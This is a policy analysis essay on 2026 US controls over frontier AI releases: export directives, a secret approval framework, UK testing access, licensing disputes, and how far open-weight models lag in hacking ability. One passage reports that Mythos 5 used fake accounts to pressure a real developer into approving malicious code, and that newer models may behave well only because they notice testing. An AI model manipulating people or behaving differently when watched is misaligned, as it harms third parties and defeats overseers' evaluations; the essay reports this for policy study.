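Allies were no better informed in August, when the White House finished the voluntary framework and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

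### The request to keep models from British testers

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and misuse. Leading developers voluntarily let it examine their models before release. Anthropic included it in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without giving the UK AI Security Institute a chance to test it, Jones (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Similar American organisations did get access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".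 In the same period the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated critical for cybersecurity, so it had not lost all access to new American models.

The probable explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

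If that was the policy, it can only have affected the order of testing, because the institute had worked on both Fable 5 and Astra. The stated aim also fits some models better than others. Mythos 5.1 went to a closed group, so withholding it from British officials did limit the number of users. But two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Once a model is on general sale, withholding it from government testers does not protect American networks from its ordinary customers.

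A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

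The reversal came 17 days after the request became public. If the institute received Mythos 5.1 only then, it waited 40 days after the launch, about twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June.

In a speech in London the next day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan called the institute "a brilliant part of the British state" and gave it a significant role in work on technical standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. That role may give Britain more influence over testing, but it does not guarantee access to models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to create that power. They advise the institute to do more work that does not depend on early access, such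 as setting standards for commercial testing firms.

The European Union's AI Act gives its AI Office the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the office access voluntarily because it is also their regulator. Developers have been comfortable sharing models with Britain's institute, which cannot punish them, but they can stop sharing whenever Washington asks.

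### What the British institute adds to testing

The institute employs over a hundred technical experts, and its tests of unreleased models have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. For example, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. American officials later shut the model down over a far narrower bypass, so the institute was looking for the kind of weakness that worried them.

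The institute also has more freedom to disagree with a developer. During one of its evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models had noticed they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside the test. A developer that examined only its own results would have less reason to pursue the second explanation. A cautious American official could also cite the episode as a reason for caution, because a test that reaches a real person outside the laboratory carries its own risks.

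American evaluators could not easily have replaced the institute on Mythos 5.1. METR (2026), an independent research group, had ten business days of access before the release and could see the model's reasoning. But it assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not its ability to hack, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines hacking ability, but a British minister who relied on CAISI alone would have to accept another government's judgement about the danger to British hospitals and banks.

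A second team of testers is useful even when the first is very good. Suppose American testers find 70% of the serious faults in a model's safeguards, and British testers, working independently, find 50%. The Americans alone would miss 30%, but the two teams together would miss 15% (0.3 × 0.5). The real improvement is probably smaller, because testers trained in similar methods tend to miss the same things. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. They would keep Inspect if the institute lost early access to models, but the institute's staff would have less chance to learn how the software needs to change to test new ones.

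Delay removes part of this benefit even if British testers eventually get every model, because a fault they find after release is already available to attackers. If they had found it before release, the developer could have spent some time fixing it first.

### Two readings of the American interest

Supporters of exclusive early access think the United States should secure its own systems before anyone else gets a model that can attack them. American companies built the models, and sharing them with a foreign partner, even a friendly one, adds another place where a model or its results could leak. The best evidence for this view is that outsiders had already gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, also told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

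Irving's warning also weakens the case for excluding the institute, because a state that can steal a model from its developer does not need to go through the British government. The official who explained the September request did not accuse the institute of any leak, and the institute had been handling unreleased models for nearly three years. The case for excluding foreign commercial customers is stronger, because there are many of them and officials in Washington cannot easily check who they are.

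Opponents think exclusivity drives customers away from the United States and makes its allies easier to attack. RANE, a risk analysis company, judged that the June restrictions risked losing foreign sales to Chinese rivals. A Chinese developer can tell a buyer who has just seen Fable 5 withdrawn that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. How much capability the buyer would give up by switching depends on how far Chinese models lag behind, which is disputed.

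Chinese models were popular abroad in 2026. Qwen was the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Huawei was marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. But downloads are free, so they are weak evidence of lost revenue, and Chinese models also attract users because they are cheap. Showing that the June restrictions caused a shift would require evidence that foreign customers left American suppliers faster afterwards than before. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as RUSI notes, American developers do not disclose who their global customers are. A shift could also take years to appear, since governments and large companies tend to change suppliers slowly.

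The argument about allied security depends on how closely allied and American networks are connected. An attacker who breaks into a British software supplier may be able to reach its American customers through an update or a shared account. When an engineer in London finds and reports a browser flaw, it gets fixed for users in Chicago too. Butcher reported that the British government plans to use frontier AI to defend its own departments. An interruption in access could therefore weaken networks that exchange sensitive information with Washington.

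This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many repairs allies missed in June or September. The harm would also depend on who was excluded. Keeping Mythos from a foreign retailer for a month would hardly affect American security, but Americans could be exposed along with everyone else if the company that maintains a widely used operating system went without it.

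## Objections to an unpublished and informal approval process

Many critics of the June restrictions accept that the government may sometimes need to hold back a dangerous model, but they object that officials decide by rules outsiders cannot read, with no known deadline or way to appeal. Five Democratic senators made this complaint in a letter to six senior officials on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that even a justified intervention can do wider harm if the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

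The senators asked what standard a model must meet, which laws officials would use to restrict one, and which agency decides. They wanted to know whether a developer gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline and an appeal. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a danger that justifies withdrawing a model, and how they record the changes they ask developers to make. Fable 5's new classifier was one such change.

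### The argument that approval has become licensing

A licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. Executive Order 14409 says it creates no such system for AI models, but several policy experts think the United States now has one in practice.

Dean Ball, who briefly helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that leading developers now need "an explicit green light" from the government. He could accept that requirement, but he worried that nobody knew how to meet it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that even the administration did not seem to know which precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

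Ball compared this process with that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The law lists the FDA's grounds for rejecting a drug. The agency must explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal, first within the agency and then in court. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he argues that even a strict regulator is easier to deal with when the law binds it too.

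Official signals before Fable's launch were also contradictory. According to Ball, presidential adviser David Sacks had said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. The president then signed an order disclaiming any licensing. Ball argued that on paper Anthropic had every reason to think it could launch, but he thought the company was naive to rely on that while it was fighting the Pentagon.

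Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities" to create a "backdoor licensing regime". Kahn (2026) quoted him in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* and agreed that licensing had become mandatory in practice, though not in law.

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made this argument at the greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He pointed out that officials now influence three things a licensing authority would control: the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. In his view, the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

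Conner was most worried about political abuse. Under secret rules, he wrote, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Both cases were hypothetical. Conner conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

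In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority at least plausible but also criticized the process, calling the June directive a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed facts. He argued that Congress has to set the standards and the procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

"Licensing" exactly describes what happened to Anthropic, because the directive required a licence, but it fits other developers less well. A company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law at once, whereas a developer that ignores the voluntary framework breaks no law unless officials invoke some other power. This difference matters little to the few developers whose models worry officials, since the Commerce Department can stop a model on the day its letter arrives. It matters much more to the many companies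 that build weaker models, and the order does not ask those companies to seek approval.

### Why a voluntary request is hard to refuse

The White House answers that participation is voluntary, and OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But a developer will probably give more weight to what Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July, when he warned that his export-control bureau had other tools.

A rough calculation suggests why developers feel pressure to comply. Suppose complying delays a launch by 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, and refusing risks a 40-day shutdown, roughly what FutureSearch forecast for Fable in June. If only lost days mattered, the developer should comply only if it put the chance of a shutdown above about one in three (13 ÷ 40). But a shutdown also breaks products that customers have already built and can frighten investors, so a much smaller chance may be enough to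 make a developer comply.

The government can also hurt a developer without acting against its new model. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the government is a significant customer of many AI companies. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract talks failed.

Conner argued that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every later model. As evidence, he quoted Sam Altman's post from the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, which called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning open access. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's report that OpenAI had offered officials its own staggered release plan earlier in the week, though OpenAI may have drafted the plan only after officials raised the subject. Either way, the company accepted tighter limits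 than it wanted.

None of this proves that officials would punish a refusal. They may have made the requests sincerely and might have accepted a refusal. A developer could test this by refusing and keeping its model on sale, but few companies would want to be the first.

### Whether export law reaches a model on an American server

The threat is only as strong as the law behind it, and lawyers disagree about whether the June directive was legal.

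The Commerce Department normally controls exports through published regulations. It instead sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which binds a single company at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, applied to every foreign national in the world.

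The shortcut also avoids checks inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences. Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

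The directive also covered "deemed exports", which the regulations define as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil. Its legality depends partly on whether using a hosted model counts as a "release" of the model's technology to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the definition would have to be stretched considerably to cover such use. A user types a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not, on its own, a release. It has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the export rules.

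The same essay compares a chat with Fable to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The rules on deemed exports cover source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code. It is therefore hard to see why a chat with Fable should count as a controlled release on the grounds, which the government might argue, that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

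Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model, and the legal argument is different for each. The table applies his distinctions and the Harvard analysis to four situations, assuming that the department is allowed to control the model.

| Situation | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Someone sends the model's weights to a computer in Toronto | Yes |
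| A Canadian on a work visa handles the weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in London sends the hosted model a prompt and reads the answer | Unsettled, though earlier rules suggest not |
| The answer contains information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool | Possibly, but the June letter controlled the models and did not mention particular answers |

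The government's case is therefore strongest when applied to some of Anthropic's own foreign staff and weakest when applied to ordinary customers. Rozenshtein found this ironic, because a control on the weights could shut out researchers whom the company needed to fix the problem. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

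The letter's breadth was another weakness, because one of the two provisions it cited covers only military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries. The Harvard essay also found no explanation in the letter of how military intelligence would use the models. The other provision, on emerging technology, is broader and gives the department a stronger basis for the letter.

Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued on 23 June, also raised a constitutional argument. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considered the company's claim under the major questions doctrine its most important. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to give clear permission before an agency takes a step of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the president's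 emergency tariffs.

No court decided the matter in Legion's case. The company dropped its suit after Anthropic's foreign customers regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The Commerce Department has not given up its theory either. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the department's letter of 26 June waived the licence for Mythos 5 "including deemed exports and reexports". The waiver implies that the department thinks the requirement exists. Another short shutdown could also end before a judge rules, so developers may have to behave for years as though the theory were correct.

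Open-weight models largely avoid this problem. The export regulations exempt software that its owner has widely published, and Reddie observed that such models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The department can therefore try to stop a company from serving a model with safeguards from its own computers, but it has much less power over a model that a foreign intelligence service can download and run without safeguards.

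### The framework and the decision not to publish it

The voluntary framework could have settled many of these questions. On 3 August a White House official said it had been finished by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios expected the document to cover how officials must protect a model while they have it, including from leaks by their own staff, and which trusted partners would get early access.

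White House staff met companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. She wrote that they reviewed a "current draft" and was unsure whether the text was final. Officials told the companies that they would not publish it. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials still planned a public event later in August to promote the framework (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

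Participants in the meeting also discussed open-source models, Axios reported, but its sources did not say what officials had decided about them. The decision matters greatly to developers who publish their models' files. They could work with a 30-day government review before publication, but a trusted-partner stage would be harder to arrange, and officials could not recall a model after publication if they found a problem.

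Chris McGuire, who generally supports giving government and selected companies first access to new models, called the decision "baffling". He did not think "secret, voluntary rules" could regulate such an important technology.

In a letter of 9 September led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 signatories asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might have good reason to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and working details to be public. They added that Congress also needed this information because it was considering its own rules for frontier models.

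The letter also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left such developers out of their discussions. A developer that knows the rules can run its own tests during the government's 30-day period, but one that learns of them ten days before a planned launch may have to postpone by 20 days or go ahead and risk offending officials.

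Few small companies are close to building a covered model, so this disadvantage probably affects only a handful of developers for now. The number should grow as more companies become able to train such models. Secrecy also works against the government's own aim. Semafor found people in the industry worried that companies that had not seen the framework would know too little about it to take part. Officials would then see fewer models before release.

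Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued for the document on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists what the group requested, including the framework and information about the participating companies and the legal authority behind the process.

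The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then told Protect Democracy in a letter that the government would not hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The executive order classifies the test and its threshold, but not the framework, so officials need a separate reason for each unclassified part they withhold. Protect Democracy is still not automatically entitled to every page, because the act also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and some internal deliberations.

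### Who counts as a trusted partner

The executive order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a software company left off the list cannot tell what it would have to change to get on it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the list was still unknown to the public and much of the industry. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

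A company might be left out because officials think its systems are unimportant or its security is poor, because they have not heard of it, or because the AI developer never put its name forward. Each reason would call for a different response. A hospital network with weak security could hire more security staff, for instance, but that would not help if it was left out because nobody had proposed it.

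Foreign governments face the same uncertainty. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them. This had already become a practical concern for at least one ally in September, when the White House asked for new models to be kept from British testers until American officials had finished.

### How later releases passed through the process

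Officials were already looking at new models before the framework existed. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In September a senior official said the policy for every new frontier model was American testing before British testing. If that is accurate, the government had access to the leading models of the early autumn.

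Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 roughly followed the sequence in the executive order, going only to American organisations at first, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna went on general sale three weeks later. The difference may reflect a ruling that only Mythos 5.1 was covered. It may also reflect Anthropic's own practice of limiting access to Mythos models, which began before the government was involved.

It remains unclear whether the NSA's director formally ruled on any of these models, how many days officials had with each, and whether they asked for changes. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra, which seems an obvious candidate for a covered model because OpenAI itself rated it critical for cybersecurity, and of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. None of this can be determined from launch dates, because a fast launch might mean that the review went smoothly, that the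 model fell below the threshold or that the developer did not take part.

This makes it hard to judge whether the framework has made things better than they were in June. OpenAI's customers know why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they might never have learned the reason if a government review had caused a similar delay.

### CAISSI's move towards the White House

CAISI was easier for outsiders to observe than the rest of the process, because it belonged to a standards institute and published research. By the autumn it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of 12 October that three of its senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce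 Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The offices of Kratsios and Cairncross had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. If the testers answer to the same people who seek restrictions, they may find it harder to report that a restriction is unnecessary. The concern is realistic because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had praised even Fable's original safeguards, and that praise did not help the case for the controls.

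The government can reply that testers and decision-makers need to work closely together, and a White House official mentioned coordination problems to The Information. CAISI was also never fully independent. Rasser pointed out that the commerce secretary could dismiss its leaders at will, and that it had only about 30 staff, although it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The end of publication may be a greater loss than the loss of independence, because outside researchers can check an evaluation for bias only if it is published, whoever the testers report to.

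### What the case for secrecy covers

TechRadar reported that the White House has defended some confidentiality about the evaluation as legitimate. The security argument is convincing for the classified test. Foreign intelligence services that could read the tasks would learn which attacks American agencies expect AI to make possible. A developer who knew the tasks and the threshold could train a model to fail just enough tasks to avoid review. The coalition's letter did not dispute that some secrets of this kind are necessary.

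Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. An attacker who had the list could look for the partner with the weakest defences and try to reach the model through it. Outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April. But the public already knew several of the large companies with access to Mythos, so officials could probably name most partners and withhold the sensitive ones. They could publish the criteria for joining without naming anyone.

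The security argument for secrecy does not extend to the approval procedure. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many days officials have to reach a decision, which law they rely on, or whether a developer can appeal. The same is true of the rules that protect a developer's secrets while the government has its model, apart from details of the security measures. The Commerce Department already publishes its export regulations while keeping individual licence applications confidential.

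When Axios asked about the framework in August, an official replied that the White House did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The official did not claim that publication would help an adversary. Officials may simply want to be able to change the rules quickly as models improve. Private guidance makes that easier, but it also lets them treat two similar models differently without having to explain why.

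## Does holding back a model keep its abilities from attackers?

Rules for approving releases are worth having only if holding back a model hinders attackers. A restriction prevents an attack when the attacker could have misused the model had it been on general sale, and has no other tool that works as well. The security specialists who signed the open letter argued that other models could already do what had alarmed officials in June. Officials considered Mythos better than anything else available and had just learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so they thought a restriction would help.

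A model's uplift is what it adds to the tools attackers already have. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 20 of every 100 companies it attacks with its existing tools and would break into 30 with a new model, an uplift of 10 companies. If the model's safeguards stop the group four times out of five, general release leads to only 2 more break-ins. Holding the model back prevents those 2, but the other 20 happen anyway. The uplift shrinks over time and disappears once the group can get an equally good tool elsewhere.

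### How far ahead Mythos was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Mythos had a much clearer lead in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, the day before the shutdown. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. These estimates are rough, with 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

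Some people had concluded in the spring that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models, since both scored close to the maximum.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump when it tested whole attacks. One of its simulated company networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic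 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts.

However, the network had no staff or software defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

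OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one test within three months. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model scores points for each stage of an exploit it completes, up to running arbitrary code. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. This supports the officials who called GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like". But the model is given the location of each flaw, so a high score is little evidence that it can find new ones.

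It is much less clear that Mythos was exceptional at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Mythos Preview may explain much of the rise, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them.

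Some evidence suggests that attackers could get similar abilities from other AI tools. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not show that the small models were equally useful. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

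Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantage in this work was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. That saves a human team a lot of checking, whether the team wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Whether other models could do what Fable did for Amazon

Anthropic's tests supported the open letter's claim that other models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 could write the one demonstration exploit.

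If these results are right, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers almost no added ability. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks partly on "capability gain", meaning how much more they let a user do than existing tools allow. Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on that measure.

Anthropic is the only source for the result and had an obvious interest in it. Its testers also knew which flaws they were looking for, which makes them easier to find. Amazon's test involved only known or planted flaws, so neither company's work shows whether Fable would have been better than the other models at finding new flaws in a large program.

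The letter's broader claim that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" is harder to defend. Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above every other model. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn demonstrations like Amazon's into fully autonomous attacks. Fable shared Mythos 5's underlying model, so officials had reason to worry about a better jailbreak than Amazon's.

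### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers can download an open-weight model and run it without anyone monitoring them, so restricting a model can keep from them only the abilities that open-weight models lack. The leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. Several groups have estimated how far these models lag in hacking behind closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer. They did this by finding the older closed model that performs about as well.

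In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares it with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's hacking index. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long their tasks would take a human expert, and includes a rating for the older GLM-5.

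The most recent result, from 8 December, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI in Beijing released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its files in November. AISI judged the model comparable to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones.

| Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
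| GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks; level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks; level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Index of many hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (files published in November 2026) | New simulated networks; level with Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

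These estimates agree fairly well, given how much the groups' methods differ. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed before it settled at around 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months across all abilities, not only hacking. CAISI (2026) gives a longer lag for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it estimated in May was about eight months behind overall.

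The December comparison rests on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the easiest of the new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so one model could be much better than the other. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed.

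An open-weight model can also catch up in one skill while remaining far behind in another. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6 managed in AISI's April results, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. But on ExploitBench it never reached the final stage, running its own code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for those models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Irregular, the security laboratory that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, similarly found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but had no confirmed success on Irregular's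 hardest set.

Claims that Chinese models have caught up usually rest on narrower tests. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that researchers found GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos in some searches for bugs. The security company Semgrep also found that GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 in some tests. In August, Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.3 outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

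In CyberGym, the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. Epoch AI had suspected in June that the test was too easy to distinguish the best models. The same SC Media report noted that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests. Zhipu also said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, which is stronger evidence of its practical value, though the figure comes from the developer.

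Other groups confirmed that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, though less capable than the best American models. In a test by Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that it could turn Mozilla's published security fixes into working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000, before users had received the fixes.

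### How long a restriction can work

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a restriction can keep an ability from attackers for about that long. The two June restrictions were much shorter, at 13 and 19 days. If officials held back a model for a year, attackers would have an equally capable open-weight model for the last five to eight months, while ordinary companies still could not use the restricted model to defend themselves.

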